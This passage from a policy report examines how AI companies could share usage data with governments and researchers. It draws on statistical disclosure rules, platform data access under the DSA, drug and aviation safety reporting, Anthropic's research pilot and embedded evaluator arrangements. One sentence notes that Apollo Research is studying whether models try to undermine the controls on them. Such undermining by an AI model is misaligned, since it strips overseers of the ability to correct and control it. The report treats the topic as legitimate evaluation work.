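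### Pooling by a neutral body

A neutral body can collect each company's figures separately and publish only totals, so no company receives anything the public can't see. But using an intermediary doesn't by itself make an exchange lawful. The US Justice Department accused the data company Agri Stats of unlawfully sharing information on prices, output and costs among competing meat processors.

Under a settlement proposed in May 2026, Agri Stats would stop supplying pricing data and any single company's non-public figures, including the costs of individual plants. According to the OECD, it would also have to offer most of its remaining information on reasonable terms to anyone in the United States, including the processors' customers.

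Aggregating the data does not fully protect companies from antitrust claims either. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes a statement the Justice Department filed in March in a related case about turkey producers. The department took no side on the merits, but rejected the suggestion that plaintiffs must show competitors exchanged individual companies' data. The law firm Wiley's *Recent DOJ settlements, statements provide guidance to manage information sharing antitrust risk* quotes the department's reasoning that legality depends on whether an exchange tends to suppress competition, "not on the format of the reported data".

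A national statistical agency would be a natural choice to receive AI usage data. Stein and colleagues point out that Britain's agency already receives aggregated data from payment companies. The agency should restrict access to each company's figures and release the totals to everyone at the same time, after a delay. An association run by the AI companies would be a riskier choice, because its members might see one another's figures.

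### The p-percent rule

Even a total that the agency publishes to everyone can reveal one company's volume to a rival. Official statisticians have long dealt with this problem in business surveys, and the standard methods appear in the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* by Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025). sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data* recommends the p-percent rule. If X is the total, x₁ the largest company's volume and x₂ the second largest, the agency withholds the total when:

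X − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁

The left side is the combined volume of all the smaller companies. It is also the error in the best estimate any single competitor can make of the leader's volume, because when the second-largest company subtracts its own volume from the total, it is left with the leader's volume plus that of the smaller companies.

Suppose three companies handle 70, 20 and 10 million AI requests from hospitals, and the agency sets p at 15. If the agency published the total of 100 million, the second company could subtract its own 20 million and estimate the largest company's volume at 80 million. That estimate is 10 million too high, which is within 15% of the true figure (10.5 million), so the agency withholds the total. A rule that required only three contributors would have allowed the agency to publish it.

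The table shows how other companies or a broader category would change the result, with volumes in millions.

| Situation | Volumes | Total | Second company's estimate of the leader | Smaller companies' volume | Minimum needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies | 70, 20, 10 | 100 | 80 (14% too high) | 10 | 10.5 | Withhold |
| A fourth company adds 5 | 70, 20, 10, 5 | 105 | 85 (21% too high) | 15 | 10.5 | Publish |
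| The third company splits in two | 70, 20, 5, 5 | 100 | 80 (14% too high) | 10 | 10.5 | Withhold |
| Hospitals and clinics together | 100, 60, 30 | 190 | 130 (30% too high) | 30 | 15 | Publish |

A fourth company helps only if it adds enough volume to obscure the leader's. The broader category works because the third company handles a relatively large share of requests from clinics, where the three companies handle 30, 40 and 20 million. The third company's volume is 30% of the leader's in the combined category, compared with 14% for hospitals alone. If the leader dominated clinics as well, merging the categories might not help. Merging also prevents readers from seeing hospitals separately. The agency must not publish the clinics' total of 90 million elsewhere, since anyone could subtract it from the combined 190 million to get the hospital total.

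The agency must also keep p secret. Suppose the second company knows that p is 15 and sees the total of 105 million in the table's second row. It can subtract its own requests to find that the leader and the smaller companies together handle 85 million. Because the agency published the total, the company also knows that the smaller companies' volume is at least 15% of the leader's. The leader therefore handles at most 85 ÷ 1.15, or about 73.9 million requests, which is less than 6% above the true figure.

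The rule's main drawback for AI policy is that it hides a sector's total when one company handles nearly all of the requests, which is when a regulator would worry most about dependence on a single model. The agency could ask the company for permission to publish, but the company may well refuse. Without permission, a law would have to let the agency give the total to the regulator in confidence, and let the regulator warn hospitals if the dependence became dangerous.

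## What data sharing by online platforms, medicine and transport has shown

Social media companies, health insurers, airlines and makers of automated cars already share some of their data with governments or researchers. Online platforms are the closest precedent for AI because they also record the private behaviour of hundreds of millions of people, and some of the same companies run both. Medicine and transport have had longer to learn how to calculate rates of harm from reports and use those rates to make decisions.

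### Facebook's data release through Social Science One

In 2018, newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. Facebook then agreed to supply data to researchers, although no law required it to deliver any. It would do so through a new body, Social Science One, led by the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily. Social Science One would help select the projects, and foundations would pay for them, so that Facebook could not pick friendly researchers or block unwelcome results.

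The data arrived late. In a statement republished by the Social Science Research Council, the project complained that after more than a year and a half Facebook had supplied only a "light" dataset that was "extremely limited in scientific value". King and Persily announced the full release in 2020. It contained more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web addresses, each shared publicly on Facebook more than 100 times. A typical entry was the number of women in Italy aged 25 to 34 who clicked on a given link in a given month.

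Facebook added random noise to these counts to meet a form of differential privacy. For clicks, the noise had a standard deviation of 40, so a true count of 10 could easily appear as 50 or −30. If a researcher added up 10,000 such counts, the true total would be 100,000 and the noise would have a standard deviation of 4,000 (40 × √10,000), or 4% of the total. The data were therefore good enough to compare large groups of links, but not to follow a link that few people clicked.

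The minimum of 100 public shares introduced a bias that aggregating the data could not remove. In an addendum to an earlier research note on the dataset, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) explain that people who see a fake news story are more likely to share it publicly than people who see other news, so fake stories passed the threshold more often. In December 2018, fake stories accounted for 10% of clicks in Facebook's dataset but only 2.5% in a representative panel run by the audience research company Nielsen. A minimum group size could distort AI usage data in the same way, so a company that suppresses small clusters should at least report what percentage of all conversations those clusters contained.

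Part of that 10% came from a mistake. In September 2021, after researchers had used the data for about two years, Facebook admitted that it had left out roughly half of its American users. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021) reports that the data included only people who engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear. *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (ETCentric) reports that Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error by comparing the dataset with a report on popular posts that Facebook had published in August.

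With the corrected data, the share of clicks on fake news was 7%, not 10%. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which suggests it was accidental. Specialists used the data for two years without noticing the error, because they had nothing to compare the data with until Facebook published a second set of figures. An agency that receives AI usage data could ask early for a total it can check elsewhere, such as the number of users a company reports to investors.

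### The closure of CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle, a tool owned by Facebook's parent company Meta, let journalists and researchers search posts from public pages and see how many reactions, comments and shares each received. A New York Times journalist used it to publish daily lists of the most popular links on Facebook, which right-wing commentators often dominated. Facebook objected, fairly, that a post can draw many comments without reaching many people, but only Facebook had the figures on views. It began publishing some of them in August 2021, in the report that Giglietto used to find the missing users.

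*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how X (formerly Twitter) ended free data access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024. Most newsrooms could not use Meta's replacement, the Meta Content Library. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check whether new protections for teenagers work, such as the default time limits that Meta agreed to in an American settlement in August 2026.

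The same could happen to the datasets that AI companies now publish voluntarily. A ministry that relies on one of them for a forecast should have an agreement that requires the company to give notice before it stops publishing the data or changes its method.

### What the Digital Services Act makes platforms publish

Under the strictest rules of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), summarised in Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must give researchers access to data. They must also assess the "systemic risks" they create, such as harm to minors or to elections, and reduce those risks. The European Commission can fine services that break these rules up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

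The companies must also pay for a yearly audit and report on their content moderation twice a year. They choose their own auditors (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*), but the audits are not always favourable. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub's auditor rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub still refuses to introduce site-wide age checks, so an unfavourable audit doesn't necessarily change what a company does.

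The risk reports contain many numbers that are hard to interpret. TikTok reported that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir note that it is unclear whether these are all the AI-generated videos on the platform. Without the total, readers cannot work out what share TikTok labels.

Platforms must also send an entry to a public database whenever they remove or restrict something a user posted, giving the reason and stating whether software made the decision. The European Commission (2025) offers a dashboard and other tools for analysing the entries, which appear almost in real time. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined 353 million entries that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found that the platforms only partly followed its structure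 and that many records were inconsistent, most of all those from X.

Even perfect entries would count only the actions platforms took. If one platform removes more posts about self-harm than another, it may host more of them or may just search for them more thoroughly. A public database of requests that chatbots refuse would have the same weakness.

### An Article 40 request, step by step

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two kinds of access to platform data. They can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts anyone can read. For internal data, a national regulator must first approve them as "vetted researchers" (Coimisiún na Meán, *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025). Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, matters because many of the largest platforms have their European base in Ireland.

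The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch made one of the first requests for internal data. It wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a Google search, and how many just read Google's AI-generated summary, called an AI Overview. AlgorithmWatch argues that these summaries threaten media pluralism, one of the risks the DSA covers. Its question is about usage and needs only counts, so it resembles what a government might ask an AI company. A request of this kind goes through seven steps:

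1. **Check the alternatives.** The researcher looks at the catalogue of internal data that the platform must publish, and checks that public data would not be enough.
2. **Write the application.** She shows that she works for a research organisation and is independent of commercial interests. She also explains which risk she is studying, why she needs these data for this period, how she will protect them and what she will publish.
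3. **Submit it.** She can apply to the regulator in her own country, which gives an opinion, or directly to the regulator in the country where the platform is established. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages the first option because it expects so many applications.
4. **Wait for a decision.** The regulator where the platform is established decides, within about 80 working days.
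5. **The regulator orders access.** It sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets the conditions, such as the use of a secure computer system. Platforms can suggest conditions, but under the European Commission's detailed rules the regulator has the last word.
6. **The platform may object.** It has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. The law firm Matheson lists mediation as the next stage, and notes that a platform may also have to go to court quickly if it thinks the researcher is entitled to nothing.
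7. **The researcher gets access.** She can lose it again if she breaks the terms.

Getting access to platform data is hard in practice. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a research team's application for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the system opened. On 19 February 2026, Coimisiún na Meán rejected the application, which had failed five of seven criteria.

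The team included two computer scientists and a legal scholar. All had experience of such research, and two had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. They still could not prove that they were researchers, because their documents were not in English or Irish. They also had not sufficiently justified the data and time periods they requested, or shown that they could keep the data secure. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that a request is a legal procedure rather than something like a grant application, and that universities should involve their lawyers and security staff from the start.

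### Where applications and enforcement stand

National regulators had received 49 applications for internal data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and their subjects included illegal content, advertising and AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that no researcher had obtained access seven months after the system opened.

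This may have changed since. In September, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reported that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study AI Overviews. AlgorithmWatch's own announcement, from the week the rules took effect, mentions only the request. Either way, Article 40 has so far produced little evidence from internal data about risks.

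The Commission has been tougher on access to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures in researcher access (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*). Among other failings, X had interpreted too narrowly who counted as a researcher. Its terms of service also barred people from independently collecting public posts (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

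In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix these problems and gave it six months, although the board of national regulators had found the plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023, so researchers who study X will have waited more than three years before anyone can judge the remedy.

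In October 2025, the European Commission also provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data. In response to other findings from that month, Meta has since made binding commitments on how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

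The DSA will soon apply directly to part of the AI industry. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and it lists 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI must comply from January 2027, when researchers will become able to request its internal data. Their requests will go to the busy Irish regulator because OpenAI's European company is also in Ireland.

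It is less clear which data researchers can request. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the 159.1 million are users of ChatGPT's search function, while many conversations involve no search. They see a case that ordinary chat is a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission has not decided whether it is. A researcher studying emotional reliance on chatbots may therefore have to argue that the law covers ordinary chat before she can make her case for the data.

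### Drug safety: reports of harm and Sentinel

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learns about side effects in two very different ways. In the older system, doctors and patients may choose to report a suspected side effect, and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. The FDA removes patients' names and publishes much of the data. Nobody knows how many side effects go unreported, and the reports do not show how many people took the drug.

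Comparing drugs by the number of harms reported can be misleading. According to the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, the FDA received 3,781 reports of serious harm linked to the blood thinner dabigatran in 2011, compared with 1,106 for warfarin, the standard alternative. But dabigatran had been on the market for only about a year, and doctors tend to be more likely to report problems with new drugs. They had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding, so they had less reason to report another case.

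The FDA could check this with Sentinel, a system Congress had required it to build. Health insurers and other organisations keep their patients' records on their own computers, in a common format. The FDA sends them all the same program, and each runs it on its own records and returns mainly counts and other summaries. The FDA gets both the number of patients who bled and the number who took the drug, without a central database of medical records.

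In 2012, the FDA used the pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin. Serious bleeding was about twice as common with warfarin, so the FDA left its advice on dabigatran unchanged. But the comparison did little to adjust for differences between the patients. In 2014, a more careful FDA study of over 134,000 older patients found fewer strokes and deaths with dabigatran but more bleeding in the stomach and intestines. Knowing how many people took each drug corrected the first impression, but the FDA still needed comparable groups of patients to see how the drugs' risks differed.

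Voluntary reports can justify a decision even when better data are reassuring. In 2020, the FDA required its most prominent warning on the asthma and allergy drug montelukast after receiving reports of suicidal thoughts and other psychiatric effects, including 82 reported suicides among users since 1998. A Sentinel study had found no higher risk than with inhaled steroids, but the FDA reasoned that people with mild hay fever had safer options and would lose little by switching.

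Chatbot regulators will probably face similar choices, since suicidal thoughts are also common among people who never use chatbots. Sentinel is a good model for collecting the figures, and the request about doses of medicine already works in much the same way. The common format would be the difficult part, because insurers have standard codes for diagnoses but AI companies have none for conversations about self-harm.

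Stein and colleagues add that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standardised corrective actions. The FDA, for example, can change a drug's label or withdraw the drug. An agency that collects AI usage data without comparable powers might prevent few of the harms it learns about.

### Confidential reports and pooled data in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

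The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a system for reporting such near-misses the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others now report incidents to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for unintentionally breaking a rule if the person reports it within 10 days, unless the incident involved a crime or an accident.

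These reports help explain why people make mistakes, which instruments alone cannot show. They cannot be used to calculate reliably how often mistakes happen, because people choose what to report. Airlines therefore also analyse data recorded on routine flights, such as speed and altitude, and since 2007 many have pooled this data through a programme run by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Analysts can work out, for example, how many landings in every thousand begin with an approach that is too fast. Airlines can compare themselves with the industry average without seeing a competitor's figures, and the FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish honest mistakes.

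Good data did not prevent an army helicopter and an airliner from colliding near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. In its preliminary report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times since October 2021, a period with 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings at the nearby airport. In 85 of these cases they had come much closer. The FAA had data on both the close encounters and the total take-offs and landings, but had not closed the helicopter route.

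Independent investigators may be as important as the data. Stein and colleagues cite evidence that transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. This may be because poorer countries have less money to act on the boards' findings.

### Automated vehicles and the number of miles driven

In 2021, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars or advanced driver assistance. Companies had to report serious crashes within a day. In 2025, NHTSA extended this deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of some less serious crashes. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep some details confidential.

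The first figures, published in June 2022, covered about ten months. Companies had reported 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance, including 273 Teslas and 90 Hondas. NHTSA warned against using these counts to rank companies by safety, but many readers did. The agency did not know how many miles each company's cars had driven with the system switched on. Teslas also send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often learn about a crash only if a customer complains.

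If one company reports 30 crashes in 10 million miles and another reports 10 in 1 million, the second has a third as many crashes but more than three times the rate (10 per million miles compared with 3). Even the rates would not be comparable if one company drove mainly on motorways and the other in city centres. Differences in reporting also distort comparisons with human drivers. NHTSA estimates that 60% of human drivers' crashes that only damage property are never reported to the police, whereas operators of automated cars have had to report many minor crashes. Comparing serious crashes is fairer because they are less likely to go unreported.

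A duty to report also doesn't guarantee an honest report. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise later paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000. Regulators could establish what happened because the car's cameras had recorded it. An AI company's conversation logs could serve the same purpose if a regulator has the power to inspect them and the company has not deleted them.

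### Payment data for official statistics

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) regularly receives payment data that describe ordinary behaviour, unlike crash reports, which are filed when something goes wrong. Stein and colleagues suggest this arrangement as a model for monitoring AI use. During the pandemic, the ONS tracked consumer spending using data on the daily payments that card processors made to about 100 large retailers. The data did not include individual purchases and were available within days, while conventional surveys took weeks.

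The ONS had to interpret card spending data with care because many people switched from cash to cards during the pandemic, so card spending could rise even if total spending did not. Similarly, Codex usage can rise because programmers move from ChatGPT, even if their total AI use does not. A regular data feed is most useful if it covers all the main products and is combined with an occasional survey of what else people use.

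### Which lessons carry over to AI

AI differs from these industries in two ways that matter for sharing data. First, a conversation with an AI reveals much more about a person than a flight record does. Flight data describe what an aircraft did and could embarrass at most a few crew members. Olaizola Rosenblat notes that in a single chat, a user may reveal their job, health concerns, location, political leanings and emotions.

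Second, harm from AI is usually harder to attribute. Investigators can reconstruct a crash from wreckage and recordings, and they know when it happened. If a teenager becomes isolated after months of talking to a chatbot, even the complete conversations would not show whether the teenager would have become isolated anyway.

| Lesson | Where it comes from | Does it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|---|
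| Send the question to the data | Sentinel | Yes, once companies share definitions. They already classify conversations on their own systems. |
| Ask for a denominator with every count | Side-effect and crash reports | Yes. Users and conversations take the place of patients and miles, but nobody can count the use of open-weight models on private machines. |
| Compare two sets of figures from the same company | Facebook's missing users | Yes, and this needs no access to conversations. |
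| Put access into law | CrowdTangle and the DSA | Mostly. The law must clearly cover ordinary chat and agents, and researchers need help with the procedure. |
| Collect regular totals from ordinary use | Card payments | Yes, if the totals cover every major product. |
| Protect people who report their own mistakes | Aviation reports to NASA | Partly. It could encourage engineers to report safety failures, but a company should not escape penalties for harm it knew about and ignored. |
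| Pool detailed records from every company | Flight data | Mostly not. Companies can pool counts, but pooled conversations would expose users. |
| Find the cause of each incident | Crash investigations | Sometimes. It may work when an agent deletes a database, but rarely for loneliness or lost jobs, where comparisons between groups are more informative. |
| Give someone the power and duty to act | Drug warnings and the Washington collision | Yes. Better data are of little use if no agency has to respond to them. |

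## Choosing a route from company to decision-maker

Once a decision-maker knows which figures it needs, it can use what a company publishes, negotiate for more, demand the figures by law, or ask users directly for their chat histories. The speeds in this comparison are rough, and most assume that the company already measures what the decision-maker needs.

| Route | Who chooses the question | Who runs the analysis | Who can block publication | How fast |
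|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company publication | The company | The company | The company | Within about a month of the period covered, for OpenAI's Signals |
| Outside researchers' questions, run by the company | The researchers, within the limits of the company's tool | The company | The company, on grounds set out in a contract | About six months in Anthropic's pilot |
| Embedded assessors | The assessors and the company together | The assessors, usually on the company's premises | The company, by redacting confidential details | Weeks to months |
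| Voluntary agreement with a government | Both sides, by negotiation | Usually the company | Depends on the agreement, and the company can usually walk away | Months to negotiate |
| Legal duty | A legislature or regulator | Usually the company | The regulator, or a court if the company objects | Often years to pass a law, then days to months for each report |
| Statistical agency as recipient | The agency | Companies count, and the agency adds up | The agency, if a figure would expose one company | Perhaps a year to set up, then days or weeks |
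| Data donation | The researchers | The researchers | Nobody at the company, though it can obstruct the collection | Weeks or months to recruit donors |

On most of these routes the company produces the figures itself, so a law that requires it to answer doesn't guarantee that the answer is accurate. The routes can also be combined. For example, a law could require companies to report to a statistical agency.

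### The Center for Democracy and Technology's proposals

Nicholas set out three of these routes in his August 2024 report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT). At the time, no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers or published meaningful usage figures.

In one of his examples, researchers had found that chatbots often gave wrong information about American elections, such as the wrong polling place. Google then stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions anywhere in the world. People outside Google didn't know how many users asked Gemini about elections, or what they asked, so they couldn't judge whether the ban prevented more harm from misinformation than it caused by withholding useful answers.

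His first proposal is data donation. A company could build an interface that passes a user's history to researchers with the user's permission, or let users download their history and send it themselves. Without the company's help, researchers could write a browser extension that copies what the user sees. But extensions work badly with phone apps, and companies can break them by redesigning their websites.

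Companies have also shut such projects down. In 2021, Facebook blocked a New York University extension that collected political adverts from consenting users, citing an agreement with the FTC. The FTC replied that the agreement did not forbid the project and reprimanded Facebook for using the agreement as a pretext. Nicholas therefore wants lawmakers to protect researchers who collect data with users' permission, and to assure AI companies that they won't be punished for allowing such collection.

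The second proposal is a transparency report on use in high-risk areas such as health, finance and education. Companies could describe the most common uses they find or answer questions from outside experts. Nicholas expects the experts' questions to produce more useful reports, but warns that companies may struggle to answer them. For example, if the news reports that someone fell ill after following a chatbot's advice, a company may not be able to tell whether people asking about the disease have it, are curious, or are testing the chatbot.

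The third proposal, giving researchers direct access to company data, poses the greatest privacy risk. Researchers could work inside a secure system that prevents them from removing conversations, or the company could run their queries for them. Nicholas was unsure whether any such safeguard would be enough, so he recommended pilots.

He also tried to limit the company's control. The company could vet researchers and turn away bad actors, but it should not have final approval of what they publish or require them to keep their findings secret. A neutral third party could help select the projects. These conditions are a useful standard for judging what companies have done since.

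### Anthropic's pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR

Anthropic tried the third proposal in a 2026 pilot, described in its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Three outside groups wrote the questions and Anthropic ran them. The groups were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models.

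The partnerships began in February. Each group submitted a proposal and a set of questions, and Anthropic staff helped put the questions into a form the system could run. After a trial run on the public WildChat conversations and approval by its legal and privacy teams, Anthropic ran the questions on Claude conversations from April and May.

Once staff had reviewed the results, the researchers had about 60 days to analyse them and share a first write-up with Anthropic. Anthropic checked the write-ups for accuracy and asked for some corrections to how they described its method. Its contracts limited its review to accuracy, users' privacy, confidential company information, and details that could help people break its rules, so the researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company.

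| Group | Sample | Early findings | Withheld or edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | In over half, people delegated a consequential task. In nearly three quarters, people set the direction and Claude assisted | 1.9% of clusters, with 4.28% of conversations |
| Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | When Claude was warm, people tended to be more positive. When it refused or disagreed, they tended to push back | 3.33% of clusters, with 3.85% of conversations |
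| METR | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | Newer models save users significantly more time than older ones | 1.8% of clusters, with 2.96% of conversations |

The Stanford result is probably the most useful to a government. The Stanford group found that people were especially likely to bring consequential work to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, above all on law and money, whereas earlier research suggested that they kept such work for themselves. But "consequential" here covers any task that affects other people or is hard to undo, so Maya's notice to her staff would probably count.

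The Oxford result is harder to interpret. Claude judged both its own behavior and the user's feelings, so if it reads a friendly exchange as pleasant for everyone, the two would appear linked even if the user felt nothing. It is also unclear which came first, since a cheerful user may make Claude warmer.

METR compared how long tasks took with Claude's estimate of how long they would have taken without AI. It checked the estimates against known times from an earlier study of software developers and found a correlation, but the estimates could still all be too high. Suppose a task takes an hour without AI, but Claude's estimate is 90 minutes. If developers finish it in 30 minutes with an older model and 20 with a newer one, METR would calculate speedups of 3 and 4.5 when the true ones are 2 and 3. Either way, developers work 1.5 times as fast with the newer model as with the older one, so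 the comparison between models is more reliable than either speedup.

#### The cost and the delay

Anthropic (2026) calls the pilot "slow" by the standards of an AI company and "resource intensive", and says both problems make it hard to expand. Anthropic paid for all the runs but does not say how much they cost. When it published the results in late August, more than six months after the partnerships began, only the Stanford group had finished its write-up.

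Protecting users caused much of the delay. Anthropic's own researchers spend several weeks refining their questions after looking at each set of results. Outside researchers would have needed a new privacy review for every set, so they had to test their questions on WildChat instead. People use WildChat more than Claude for casual and creative purposes, and some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude. A government could reduce this problem by asking for counts in a few fixed categories, which need less review than hundreds of written descriptions.

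#### How independent the studies were

The researchers chose what to study and what to conclude, whereas a company makes those choices in its own publications. Anthropic says the researchers pursued research its staff would not have thought of. It also released the exact results that the three groups received, so others can check whether the groups' conclusions follow from them.

Anthropic kept control of everything before that point. It chose the partners, all of whom it already knew, although CDT had suggested that a neutral third party choose them. It also drew the samples, ran every query with its own model, and had the final say over which results to share. The researchers never saw the conversations, so they could not check whether Claude had labelled them correctly. They also could not study businesses, because the pilot left out the Team and Enterprise plans and the API.

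The redactions were small but selective. Anthropic shared most descriptions of misuse and withheld those that explained how users got around its safeguards. This is a sensible precaution, but anyone studying how often safeguards fail would lack the most relevant clusters. The Oxford percentages also leave out the badly worded question that Anthropic removed entirely. Anthropic told each group what it had changed and why.

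The pilot is therefore good evidence on questions where Anthropic has little reason to influence the answer. It would be weaker evidence on whether Claude harms its users, although nothing suggests that Anthropic tampered with the results. A regulator using this route to study a harm would need an outsider to check the sample and the labels.

### What embedded assessors may see

Embedded assessors work inside a company for an outside organisation. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports. The company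 can, however, require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, assessors receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on the evaluation. These include saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems.

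That list does not include records of how customers use ChatGPT. The monitoring systems might contain some, but OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for instance, describes a four-month investigation by six people into whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The investigators will look at use by OpenAI's own staff, from which a health or labour ministry could learn almost nothing about the public.

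Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture could extend further, to usage data, because some Anthropic employees study it. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) mainly describes access to training, decisions about releasing models, and staff. It adds that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Even full employee access would not necessarily include conversations, since Anthropic's researchers see only clusters and counts when they use its system.

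The terms of access vary a lot. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its six weeks of access are "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides on each request for more access, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce will publicly list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

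Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four choices but argues that the terms fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. The terms still seem better than the earlier ones. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve an entire post by METR (2026) about the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the new terms, as Apollo describes them, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

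#### A redacted report reaches Parliament

A company's right to redact can matter as much as a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say so and to describe the important redactions.

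On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the British parliamentary committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the report. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland replied a week later that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information, which might help other AI developers move faster (White, 2026). She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

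Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a copy by 11 December. He argued that the reason for withholding commercial secrets from the public does not apply to a committee that would keep them confidential. His argument is strong, although a committee of politicians may be less able to protect a secret than a statistical agency. It would help if contracts with assessors named the public bodies entitled to the full report. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce names only a committee of OpenAI's own foundation.

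### Agreements between companies and governments

Agreements between AI companies and governments more often concern testing models than measuring how they are used. An exception is the memorandum Anthropic signed with Singapore in October 2026. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the memorandum covers safety, model evaluation and research on adoption, and that Anthropic offered data from its Economic Index.

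Anthropic already publishes much of the index, but Singapore would gain something new if it received industry figures too commercially sensitive to publish, or if Anthropic added a question at its request. The UK's AI Economics Institute has a broader arrangement, in which four companies have agreed to share insights on AI use in the British economy. "Insights" could mean a monthly table or an occasional presentation, so the working group should settle which before anyone bases a forecast on the data.

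A company can also decline to cooperate. In September 2026, Anthropic chose not to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). A government that depends on voluntary data could face the same refusal, most likely when the figures are bad. A data-sharing agreement should at least specify the figures, their definitions, the delivery dates and how much notice the company must give before it stops sharing.

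### What the law requires

Most new AI laws require companies to report incidents, but few if any require them to report usage figures regularly. So a regulator may learn within days that a model contributed to a death, but not know how many people use the model for the same purpose.

| Law or code | Duty to report incidents | Duty concerning usage |
|---|---|---|
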